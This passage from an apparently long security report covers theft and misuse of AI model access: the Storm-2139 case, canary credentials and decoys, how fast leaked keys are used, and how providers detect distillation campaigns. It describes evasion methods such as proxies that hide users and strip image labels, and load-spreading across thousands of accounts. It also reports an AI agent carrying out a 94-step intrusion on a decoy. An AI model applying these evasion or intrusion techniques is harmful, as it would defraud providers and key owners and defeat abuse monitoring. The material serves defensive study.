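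If Anthropic did learn of the group from Bloomberg, the dwell time was about two weeks. That is close to the 14-day median that Mandiant reports for network intrusions, but only by coincidence, since it ended when an informant chose to talk to a journalist and might otherwise have been much longer. A person connected to the group also told Bloomberg that it had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, but if it is true, the group may have gone unnoticed for longer than the Mythos case indicates.

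### From stolen keys to named people: Storm-2139

Few victims of stolen access publicly identify who was responsible. Microsoft did in its case against a group it calls Storm-2139, and its court filings describe much of its method. The filings contain Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. According to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the company found in late July 2024 that a group was using customers' API keys to generate images that Microsoft prohibits. It then investigated and learned that the keys had been stolen from customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Seven months after discovering the misuse, Microsoft still didn't know exactly how the group had obtained all of the keys.

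The content of the group's requests, rather than their volume, therefore exposed it. In the complaint, Microsoft describes how it monitors Azure for abuse. Software classifies prompts and images by the kind and severity of harmful content, and other software looks for customers whose requests repeatedly break the rules. Authorized employees may then review the flagged material. If they confirm the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain. If the key was stolen, that email could reveal the theft, since the customer would know nothing about the images. Microsoft doesn't say whether that happened here.

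This kind of monitoring misses thieves whose requests don't break the content rules. Microsoft lists three users of the group's tools who gained unlawful access but don't appear to have made any prohibited images. It describes them as newly discovered, and probably found them by investigating the tools, since its content filters would have had nothing to flag in their requests. Microsoft also allows some customers with sensitive data to opt out of abuse monitoring, and then stores none of their prompts or results. If a thief stole one of those customers' keys, Microsoft would have no content to examine.

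The misuse could have gone on for anything from a few days to most of a year before Microsoft discovered it. SC Media's *Alleged Azure OpenAI exploitation by hacking group under Microsoft crackdown* places it in July and August 2024, which would mean that Microsoft noticed within weeks. But Rewterz, a security company, dates the public code of the group's main tool to November 2023, about eight months before the discovery. That doesn't prove that anyone was using the tool with stolen keys from the start.

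The tool, called de3u, gave users a simple form for requesting images. It sent each request to a reverse proxy, which worked much like a transfer station's server. The proxy forwarded the request to Azure with a stolen key, returned the image and hid the user from Microsoft. Azure labeled each image with its source, and the group's software could replace that label with its own.

The same infrastructure also left evidence. The proxy saved images on a rented Amazon server in Virginia. The group distributed de3u through a public web page and kept its code on GitHub under an alias, as did the operator of a related proxy. Microsoft could use these traces to connect aliases with particular tools, but would need more evidence to identify the people behind them.

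Microsoft sued ten unidentified people on December 19, 2024 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). The court allowed it to seize a website that the group depended on, and the filings became public on January 10, 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members then began speculating about the defendants' identities in online channels that Microsoft was watching. One post said that a member known as "Fiz" had revealed a real first name on two programming sites, and another linked to a matching LinkedIn profile. Other posts gave personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers, blaming one another, and some of the emails gave aliases and described who was selling stolen Azure access.

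On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four people, whom it placed in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Tracing took about seven months from the discovery of the misuse, including five months before the lawsuit.

Microsoft attributes the identifications to its own investigation and to evidence obtained through the lawsuit, but does not say how much each contributed. The members' carelessness and quarrels clearly helped, and Microsoft might not have identified a quieter group. It had less success identifying the people who only used the service. When it filed the amended complaint, it knew four of them only by alias and described three others by the country where they seemed to live.

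Most victims couldn't do what Microsoft did. Microsoft had its own records of the requests, a digital crime unit, outside lawyers who worked on the case for months, and a court order. With a security consultant's help, METR traced its stolen key to the server it came from, but METR doesn't identify the thief in its account of the incident.

### Why some cases become public

The most striking pattern in the publicly known cases is how often outsiders raised the alarm, but these cases are a biased sample. A victim can't easily keep a leak quiet once a journalist or an independent researcher has discovered it, whereas a company that finds one in its own logs can cancel the key, pay the bill and tell nobody. METR published its March incident voluntarily, and others in its position may well have chosen not to. Key owners therefore probably notice thefts themselves more often than these cases suggest.

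Published cases probably leave out both the shortest and the longest thefts. If a provider blocks a stolen key after ten minutes, there is hardly anything to report, and thefts that nobody notices are never reported. Published cases therefore can't establish a typical dwell time, and collecting more of them wouldn't solve the problem. They also don't show what share of leaked keys anyone uses, because a case usually attracts attention only after something has gone wrong.

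Nearly all of the confirmed thefts were also conspicuous, involving enormous charges, prohibited images or dozens of keys at once. If the thief at METR had used $20 of credits a day instead of about $28,600, using up $600,000 would have taken 82 years, and METR would have had almost no chance of noticing the difference in its totals. Yet at the price Brucato used for Claude 2, $20 buys 1.25 million tokens, which is ample for someone who wants help writing malicious code. Developers would most want to find thieves who need only a little usage for a dangerous purpose, but these thieves are the least likely to appear in case reports.

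Borrowed access is even harder to count. The Mythos group is the only clear example here, and the public knows about it because someone talked. We can infer almost nothing about how common the practice is from one well-known case.

The times in the table are dwell times unless the entry says otherwise.

| Case | How access was got | Who raised the alarm, and the sign | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2026 | Key taken from an exposed server | METR; usage that matched no evaluation | About 3 weeks |
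| METR, May 2026 | Attackers probed public services; one had a database flaw | A tip-off about the attack; an independent researcher's report of the flaw | No known misuse |
| Mexican start-up | Unauthorized use of its Gemini access | Apparently the start-up; a bill of $82,314 | About 2 days |
| Comet, October 2026 | 29 keys taken through a flaw in Opik's settings | An AI provider; unusual activity | 3 days at most |
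| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's access and a guessed address | Probably Bloomberg; an informant and documents | About 2 weeks |
| xAI, 2025 | Key published in code on GitHub | GitGuardian; a scan of public code | At least 59 days of exposure; no known misuse |
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Keys stolen from Azure customers | Microsoft; prohibited images | Unclear, from days to about 8 months |

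## Decoys and scans: how fast exposed keys are found and used

Researchers can study key theft by planting a key and waiting for a thief to use it. Investigators of real thefts usually have to reconstruct when the theft began, and they hear only of thefts that someone noticed. In one experiment with planted keys, strangers tried newly published keys after 17 minutes on average. In another, a thief tried a stolen credential on an AI model within ten seconds of taking it. Companies can also plant keys in their own systems, so that an intruder who tries one reveals the intrusion.

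### How a canary credential works

To set up a canary credential, the owner creates a key that the real service will recognise, usually with no permission to do anything. The owner then leaves it where an intruder would look, such as a settings file, a shared folder or a page of internal documentation. The owner uses each canary in only one place and records where it is. Finally, the owner sets up an alert for any attempt to use the key, even a failed one.

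The security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes a working decoy in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*. A few servers on the open internet gave Amazon cloud credentials to anyone who requested certain settings files. The credentials belonged to an account role whose policy refused every action. A harmless query to Amazon that identifies a credential's owner still succeeded, so the credentials looked real. Any use of them set off an alert and recorded what the thief had tried.

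On August 29, 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of these credentials. Within ten seconds it was using them to call the cheapest text model in Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon refused all 19 calls. The thief may have been checking that the credentials worked before selling them, or may have wanted to use the model. The researcher learned of the theft almost immediately and was not charged.

False alarms are rare because nobody has an honest reason to use a canary. The few that occur are accidents, such as when an employee or the company's own security software finds the key and tries it. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon recommends TruffleHog, a scanner that searches a company's files for keys and checks whether each one still works. Such a scanner would set off every canary it found unless the owner told it to skip them.

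An alarm from a canary key on a public page is harder to interpret, because security researchers also test the keys they find there. The alarm proves that someone tried the key, but that person may have meant no harm.

Canaries are useful for tracing because the owner has a record of where each one was placed. If the canary that sets off the alarm was only ever in one shared folder, the intruder has read that folder, and the owner should cancel any real keys in it. The alarm doesn't identify a person. If 30 people can open the folder, any of them could have leaked the canary or had their login stolen. An owner who gives each of ten contractors a settings file with a different canary can narrow the leak to one contractor's copy, though a thief may have taken it from that contractor.

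Unique canaries also link a theft to later use on a different machine. In early September, a second group stole some of hrbrmstr's credentials from one set of addresses and used them from another. Without a record of which visitor had received which credential, the theft and the use would have looked unrelated. A canary can also raise the alarm when the record of the theft is incomplete. On September 3, a machine in Brussels took a canary and set off the alarm by trying it on the same Bedrock model ten seconds later, although the decoy servers' logs had no trace of that machine.

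### How many canaries it takes

A canary reveals only a thief who tries it, so its value depends on how many keys the thief takes. Suppose a company stores *n* keys, of which *m* are canaries, and a thief takes and tries *k* of them at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* keys from *n*, and C(*n* − *m*, *k*) of those choices contain no canary. The chance of an alarm is therefore:

P(alarm) = 1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

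If five of 100 keys are canaries and a thief tries ten keys at random, the chance of missing all five canaries is 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96, or about 58%, so the chance of an alarm is about 42%. The chance of an alarm is 5% if the thief tries one key, 68% for 20 keys, and 97% for 50.

Adding canaries helps a good deal against a thief who tries ten keys. If 20 of the 100 keys were canaries, the chance of an alarm would be about 90%. For a thief who tries only one key, the chance of an alarm equals the share of keys that are canaries, so a company would have to make half of its keys canaries to catch half of such thieves.

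The number of canaries also affects how soon the alarm comes. A thief who tries all 100 keys in random order will reach the first of five canaries at about the 17th key on average, after trying about 16 real ones. For *n* keys that include *m* canaries, the average position of the first canary is (*n* + 1)/(*m* + 1). An automated script could get that far in seconds, while a careful person might take weeks.

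Real thieves don't choose keys at random, which can help or hurt the defender. The Tokyo machine took every credential it was offered, and a single canary is enough to catch a thief who takes and tries everything. The intruder who stole 29 keys from Comet might have set off an alarm if one of them had been a canary. But METR's attacker asked an AI agent for its key and received the one the agent was using. A canary in another file could have helped only if the attacker had looked for more keys.

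### Decoy servers and decoy models

A whole server can also be a decoy. Inside a private network, nobody has a reason to connect to it, so a connection is nearly as strong a sign of an intruder as the use of a canary. On the public internet, a connection is a much weaker sign because search services such as Shodan and Censys constantly scan for all kinds of servers. Public decoys are mainly useful for learning what attackers want and how quickly they arrive.

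A decoy model address is a server that appears to offer a language model to anyone who finds it. It needn't run a real model, since prepared answers may satisfy a scanner. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the title question repeated in decoy logs at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks. The senders presumably asked it because a sensible answer would show that they had found a working model they could use for free.

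Other visitors look for servers that will pass requests on to paid models. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter article, reports a finding by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning. Starting on December 28, 2025, two machines made 80,469 connections to GreyNoise's decoys in eleven days, requesting more than 73 models.

In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) give the fullest account of what happens after such a search. Their employer, Pillar Security, ran decoys that recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Bots searched the internet for exposed models. Machines connected with a resale service called silver.inc then tested what the bots had found by trying made-up keys, listing the available models and checking the quality of the answers. The service sold access to models from more than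 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the usual price.

Cohen and Fogel traced the service to someone using the alias "Hecker", because the service's administration page displayed that name and the service shared infrastructure with an older one. The decoys led the researchers to the reseller, but the clues to its operator came from the reseller's own website and network records. These clues did not reveal the operator's legal name.

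The 35,000 sessions are a poor measure of the resale operation's size. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel consider a separate group, which was looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. At GreyNoise's decoys, two machines produced more than twice as many sessions in less than a third of the time. Session counts mostly reflect how active a few scanners are, so they are little help in estimating the number of thieves.

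Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit flaws in AI software triggered MadPot's decoys about 689,000 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million times in the third. Attempts rose ninefold, but the number of attackers may have grown much less, particularly since software can now do most of their work.

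On October 3, MadPot's decoys began recording attackers who used AI agents to hunt specifically for model keys. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes the campaign. The attackers used ARTEX, a free AI tool for finding weaknesses, against servers running LiteLLM, which forwards requests to models, and Dify, which people use to build AI applications. According to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, LiteLLM servers attract attackers because one server can hold keys for every provider it sends requests to. The decoys show what the attackers were after, but not how many real servers they took keys from.

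Another MadPot decoy recorded an intrusion in more detail. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon disguised the decoy as a server that gives AI models access to outside tools. One of its fake tools appeared to hand out cloud credentials. An AI agent identified that tool 348 milliseconds after reading the tools' descriptions, and within ten seconds it had tested the credentials. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes with almost no human help. 林 notes that these included attempts to get keys for Bedrock. This was one agent on one decoy, so the times may not be typical, but hrbrmstr's thief also took ten seconds.

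A developer with a restricted model could set up decoy addresses on its own systems for models that don't exist, using the kinds of names it usually chooses. The group that reached Claude Mythos Preview reportedly found it by guessing where it was. With decoys in place, some wrong guesses would land on them and raise an alarm. This could work even when the guesser is logged in to a real account.

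### From exposure to first use

*LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment by Entro, the security company where Cabra works, that timed how quickly people find keys in public places. Entro published working Amazon keys in code on GitHub, in text on the sharing site Pastebin, and in posts to programming forums on Reddit, all places where developers often leak keys by accident. It limited the keys' permissions so that nobody could use them to generate anything with a model. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and the fastest came after nine minutes.

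Most of the requests came from automated scripts, but some came from what appeared to be a web browser, which suggests that a person made them. The visitors began by checking what the keys gave access to. One tried to look up the account's spending, and another made nine requests to see which AI models were available. Hundreds of attempts to run models followed.

Cabra doesn't say how many keys Entro planted, so the average may be based on only a few. Some of the earliest attempts could have come from researchers who routinely check leaked keys, though that explains the hundreds of attempts to run models much less well.

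Both planted-key experiments used Amazon credentials, which can give access to many services besides Bedrock. The second group that stole from hrbrmstr checked how many emails and text messages the account could send and showed no interest in models. A key from OpenAI or Anthropic is mainly useful for running models, so a thief who takes one is more likely to want it for that purpose. The experiments don't show whether thieves find OpenAI or Anthropic keys as quickly as Amazon ones, but Unit 42 describes a transfer station that used an exposed key within minutes, which suggests that some do.

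The published times differ widely because researchers start and stop the clock at different events.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| hrbrmstr | Thief takes Amazon credentials | Thief tries them on an AI model | 10 seconds |
| Faisal | AI agent reads a decoy's list of tools | Agent has tested the stolen credentials | Within 10 seconds |
| Cabra | Working keys appear on a public site | First attempt to use one | 17 minutes on average; fastest 9 |
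| 林 | New decoy goes online | First attack on its AI software | Median 107 minutes; fastest 87 seconds |
| Cohen and Fogel | Public scanning activity | Reseller's machines test the server | 2 to 8 hours on average |
| Martin | Malicious version of LiteLLM goes online | Attacker tests stolen credentials for AI models | About 4.5 hours |
| Martin | LiteLLM's master key becomes public | Attacker uses it | About 5 months |

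Amazon's median has fallen from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes, roughly an elevenfold drop. An increase in the number of attacks could explain this even if individual attackers are no faster. If attacks reach a new decoy at random times, eleven times as many attacks will cut the typical wait for the first one to an eleventh. Whatever the cause, someone who briefly puts an unprotected AI server online is now much more likely to have it found before they correct the mistake.

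The LiteLLM attack of October 2026 provides an example of such times from a real theft. Martin reports that the credential-stealing code ran whenever any Python program started on an infected machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. The four and a half hours are counted from the release of the malicious version, but many victims installed it later, so the attacker may have tested some credentials much sooner after stealing them.

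Canaries are well suited to detecting this kind of attack because malicious code that gathers whatever credentials it can find will probably take a canary along with the real ones. A developer with a canary among the cloud credentials on an infected machine could have received an alarm the same day if the attacker tested it. No affected organization has publicly confirmed a breach, so the time victims took to find out is unknown.

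LiteLLM's master key went unused for far longer, perhaps because it opened an internal tool and anyone who found it would have had to work out what it was for. Amazon and Google keys have a recognisable format, so a script can pick them out of millions of files and test them immediately. The planted-key experiments therefore probably measure how quickly thieves exploit the keys that are easiest to find and test.

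### How long exposed keys keep working

Many owners leave exposed keys active for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) tracks leaked passwords, keys and other secrets that the company confirmed were working in 2022. When the company retested them in January 2025, nearly 70% still worked, and in January 2026 more than 64% did. Owners therefore cancelled only about 9% of the remaining secrets during that year. At that rate, half of the rest would still work nearly eight years later.

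Newer leaked secrets are no more likely to have stopped working so far. GitGuardian found that 77% of the working secrets it detected in 2025 still worked when it retested them, compared with 70% of those from 2024 and 66% of those from 2023. Owners who disable leaked secrets seem to do so mostly within the first year or so. GitGuardian says companies put off replacing a key because doing so can break the software that depends on it.

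The number of exposed secrets is also growing. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found about 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Leaks of secrets for AI services rose by 81%.

These survival rates may not hold for AI keys, because GitGuardian's figures combine many kinds of secrets. The figures also leave out keys that their owners cancelled before GitGuardian could check them. Nearly all the AI keys in Fishbein's search had stopped working, but many came from old files, whereas GitGuardian started with secrets it knew were working. Neither result gives the typical lifetime of a newly leaked AI key.

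Some keys become dangerous only long after they become public. For years, Google told developers they could safely put certain keys in a web page's code, where any visitor can read them. The keys identified a customer's project to services such as Google Maps. Leon found that when a customer switched on Gemini for the same project, an existing key with no restrictions could start working for Gemini too, without warning. A stranger could then copy the key from the page, read files the customer had stored through Gemini and run up charges.

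To find out how common this was, Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live Google keys with access to Gemini. One belonged to Google and had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini interface existed. It is hard to say when a key like that leaked, because it had been public for years before someone at the company changed a setting that gave it access to a model. A company that checks its keys only when it publishes them would miss that change.

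Providers can shorten these periods by looking for leaked keys. GitHub scans public code for keys in formats that companies have registered, and reports matches to the company that issued them. That company can then cancel the key or warn its owner. Google first told Truffle Security that the behaviour of its keys was intended, then accepted the report as a bug in December 2025. It began cutting off exposed keys from Gemini and plans to block leaked keys by default.

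Automatic cancellation is probably the only response fast enough to compete with the scripts in Entro's experiment, since few owners will read a warning and replace a key within nine minutes. It can interrupt a customer's legitimate work, which may be why some companies send a warning instead. But a warning may achieve little, as with the xAI key that kept working for 59 days after GitGuardian's alert. Scanning also covers only the places the scanner can read. It won't find a key in a private folder that an intruder has opened, although a canary there might reveal the intruder.

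### What canaries miss

A thief who takes one real key and never looks for another won't touch a canary. Neither will a contractor who uses a legitimate login for unauthorized work, because the contractor doesn't need to search for a key. Attackers can also recognise some decoys, so an untouched canary is weak evidence that nobody has broken in.

Canaries could be more useful to providers than to their customers. When a canary is used, the customer learns that one of its own folders or machines has leaked, but the provider can also check which other keys the same address has used. If a transfer station adds a canary to its pool and then sends requests with 40 other customers' keys from the same server, the provider has 40 probable thefts to investigate, including some from owners who never planted a canary. This works only if the station tries the canary from an address it also uses for its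 real traffic. An honest relay that serves many customers could also look similar at first.

Canaries do not help detect fraudulent customers, who receive keys directly from the provider and have no reason to search anyone's files. The provider can catch them only by checking who is behind the account or by examining how they use it.

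## What providers report from their own traffic

The most detailed accounts of how providers find fraudulent customers concern distillation campaigns, in which a company collects answers from another developer's model in bulk to train its own. Most of these campaigns run through transfer stations. Providers have published dates and counts for several of the campaigns they found, but outsiders can do little to check the figures.

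### Thousands of accounts with ordinary usage

A provider that judges each account separately can easily miss a campaign spread across many accounts. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, while the customers thought Kimi was answering. Moonshot used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, so each account showed only light use, averaging fewer than six requests a day.

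Other campaigns sent more requests through each account. The electronics company Xiaomi used more than 1,500 accounts for over 400,000 requests, while Zhipu, a developer known outside China as Z.ai, put 770,609 exchanges (a request and its answer) through only 273 accounts. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* covers a June 10, 2026 letter in which Anthropic told two US senators about a campaign by people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. OpenAI has described a campaign against its own models, and *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports the numbers for its two busiest days.

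| Source | Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | OpenAI's models, July 24–25 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Moonshot's forwarded requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Xiaomi, March–April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 | 13 |
| eWeek | Alibaba, April 22–June 5 | Almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | 26 |
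| Anthropic | Zhipu, June | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | 280 |
| Anthropic | Alibaba's busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 | 860 |

The averages over longer periods probably understate how busy the accounts were while active, because they spread each account's traffic over the whole campaign, even if the provider banned the account on its second day.

A small excess in each account's requests becomes visible when the accounts are added together. Suppose honest accounts average 20 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 30, and a campaign's accounts average 26. One account sending 26 requests wouldn't stand out, but 5,000 accounts averaging 26 would send 130,000 a day, compared with about 100,000 from 5,000 honest accounts. If honest accounts vary independently, the standard deviation of their total is 30 × √5,000, or about 2,100. The campaign's total would then be about 14 standard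 deviations above the expected total, which would practically never happen by chance. The actual number of standard deviations would be smaller because honest accounts don't vary quite independently. Many get busier on a Monday, for example.

The excess grows in proportion to the number of accounts, *N*, while the random variation grows only with √*N*. A bigger campaign is therefore easier to detect once the provider has correctly grouped the campaign's accounts. Grouping them is the hard part, because an account's total cannot be used to identify the other accounts that belong with it.

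### Linking the accounts

Providers group accounts by what they have in common. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes accounts attributed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that sent synchronized traffic, shared payment methods and followed identical patterns. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which a program spreads requests across many accounts to get answers faster and avoid attention. Accounts run this way speed up and slow down together, and when one stops working, the others take over its share.

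Something similar happened on a larger scale with Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A provider could find the replacements by searching for accounts whose usage jumped just after the ban.

Repeated prompts are another clue. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

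Providers also look at metadata, the information that accompanies a request, such as its time and the internet address it came from. In one case from Anthropic's September report, someone opened an account with a randomly generated email address and soon began using it, exchanging tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The operator logged in through the same proxies as an account farm that Anthropic had already banned. The account turned out to be a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

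All these signals can also have innocent causes. Employees of one company may share a payment card, a prompt template and an office address, and many businesses schedule automated jobs for the same hour. A match is stronger evidence when several unusual features coincide in accounts whose holders claim to be unrelated.

Three US agencies recommended further signals in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises AI companies to monitor three things:

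- **Usage relative to subscription.** A flat monthly fee buys an allowance that many subscribers never use up. If a team of developers shares one subscription, or a transfer station resells it, usage will stay near the limit day after day.
- **Maximum use from new accounts.** Honest newcomers usually try a few things first. Operators who expect a ban have reason to use up the allowance at once.
- **Enterprise-scale throughput.** An account registered to one person may send as much as a whole company would.

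These checks work best against operators who use each account as heavily as possible, and would probably have missed Moonshot's relay. But even a threshold that catches nobody can make a campaign more expensive, because operators need more accounts to stay below it. On its busiest day, Alibaba used about 3,500 accounts for nearly 3 million exchanges. At six per account, it would have needed about 500,000 accounts. The drawback is false alarms, since a legitimate subscriber who leaves several AI agents running overnight could trip all three checks.

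### How soon providers noticed

Anthropic's February post reports that three laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: MiniMax over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic presents this as unusually early, and it was early compared with learning of a campaign from a rival's finished product. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The post doesn't give the dates when the three campaigns began or when Anthropic first noticed them, so readers can't work out how long each one ran undetected.

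In July 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days to DeepSeek, about 80 times the total it had reported in February. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its campaign, and by then it had begun forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude, as Moonshot did. Alternatively, Anthropic may have seen only part of the earlier campaign. According to the agencies' advisory, DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's first disclosure.

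Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba between April 22 and June 5 in the June letter, and more than 151 million between May and July in the September report. The June count could have been complete even though the later total is much larger, because the two periods overlap only from May 1 to June 5. If the traffic in the letter ran at a steady 640,000 exchanges a day, about 23 million of them fell in the overlap. That leaves about 128 million for the 56 days from June 6 to July 31, or about 2.3 million a day, which is below the daily peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic observed.

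That would mean the campaign more than tripled its daily traffic after Anthropic had identified it and reported it to the Senate. The June count may instead have been too low, in which case traffic grew less but Anthropic had missed more of it in June. The account numbers don't show which explanation is right. The letter gives almost 25,000 accounts, while the September report gives nearly 5,000 in the first pool and no figure for the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic must have had to decide which exchanges to count as Alibaba's.

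Anthropic knew of Alibaba's campaign by June 10 at the latest, 49 days after the first exchange it counted. It may have known much sooner, since a company is unlikely to write to senators on the day it discovers a campaign. The start date is also uncertain, because the advisory says Alibaba was already distilling Claude models in late 2025. If so, the dwell time could have been five months or more.

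OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer. Providers normally show users only a summary of this reasoning because the full version is valuable for training. Activity began on July 1, 2026, and grew until July 24 and 25, when OpenAI saw the 16,000 prompts in the table. That figure counts attempts, not successful extractions. By July 28 the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI shut the campaign down.

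Johnson writes that OpenAI first spotted the activity on July 1, which would mean it detected the activity almost immediately but took 27 days to respond. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* is vaguer. It places the "earliest observed activity" in the first week of July, and OpenAI could have found that activity in old logs after the July peak. The activity could therefore have gone undetected for anywhere from hours to nearly four weeks. The jump from 4,000 users to 15,000 is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI may have been finding accounts that had been active all along. OpenAI told the public on September 30, 64 days after the shutdown.

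Google makes the strongest claim about detection speed, saying it caught a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models in real time. That probably means its systems recognised the prompts as they arrived, though it doesn't establish how many had gone through before the first alarm. The campaign was also comparatively small, since 100,000 exchanges would have taken less than an hour at Alibaba's peak rate.

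### Who was behind the campaigns

A provider that finds a cluster of accounts can't tell from the cluster alone which company benefits from it, because a single transfer station may serve several AI laboratories along with thousands of ordinary customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and deliberately mixed the two kinds of traffic.

Anthropic relied mainly on metadata to identify who was behind the February campaigns. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it combined metadata with evidence about the servers, then compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own systems.

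If the metadata is genuine, a match to a named employee is good evidence of who sent a request. It is weaker evidence that the employer ordered the work, and weaker still that the answers were used to train a model. A match with a product schedule adds little by itself, because AI companies release models so often that almost any burst of traffic will come shortly before a release. Anthropic hasn't published the metadata, so readers can't check how close the matches are.

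In the September report, Anthropic makes more specific claims, including that Alibaba turned the exchanges into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A provider couldn't learn that from payment details or timing. But Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models, and that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Engineers who asked Claude for help with that work would have shown Anthropic what they were doing. If the claims are based on those requests, the evidence is probably much stronger than a matching address, though it is still unpublished.

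Other attributions are more tentative. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company to collect exchanges. It infers this purpose partly because the service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. An ordinary reseller might make the same choice because those are the models its customers can't easily buy.

OpenAI published the least. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, and that it didn't know whether all of the activity was related. Johnson found no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution in OpenAI's statement, and the company declined to provide more "for security reasons". That excuse is convenient but has some merit, since an operator who learns which detail exposed the accounts can change it. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article, published the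 same day as OpenAI's statement, includes no reply.

Anthropic separately accuses Moonshot of targeting Claude's hidden reasoning, which makes OpenAI's attribution more plausible. But the companies share information about these campaigns, so the two accusations may rest partly on the same evidence.

The advisory has the backing of three government agencies, but its account of DeepSeek contains an error. It says DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the dates or the list must be partly wrong. The advisory also includes GPT-oss-20b among the models it accuses Moonshot of using. Anyone can download that model from OpenAI, so using it involved no leaked access.

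Critics can also point to the accusers' interests. Anthropic's February post argues for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and OpenAI has called for sanctions on foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. Both would gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors, so there is reason to be careful with figures that depend on how broadly a company counts. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with the company's own copyright record. Authors had accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models, and in September 2025 it settled for $1.5 billion, covering roughly 500,000 works. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic is entitled to complain, but it doesn't affect the accuracy of its counts.

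A lawsuit would test the evidence better than a blog post does. Microsoft, for example, had to set out its case against Storm-2139 in court filings. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global (2026) that American AI companies have lobbied instead of suing over distillation because neither US nor Chinese law defines it clearly. Until someone sues, the accused companies have no formal chance to see and answer the evidence.

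### Sharing what they find

Some campaigns are too spread out for any one company to see in full. According to the advisory, Chinese AI companies send requests to developers directly, through cloud services, and through aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one connection and automatically conceal details about the user. They also switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. As with other resellers, only the aggregator can tell which customer sent each request. The agencies therefore recommend that developers, cloud services and aggregators compare their records.

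Anthropic says it shares technical indicators (clues that others can search for in their own records) with AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Its September report also lists internet addresses and domain names from some other kinds of misuse, so anyone can check for them. OpenAI shared information about the July campaign through groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, and warned that other companies' models had the same weakness.

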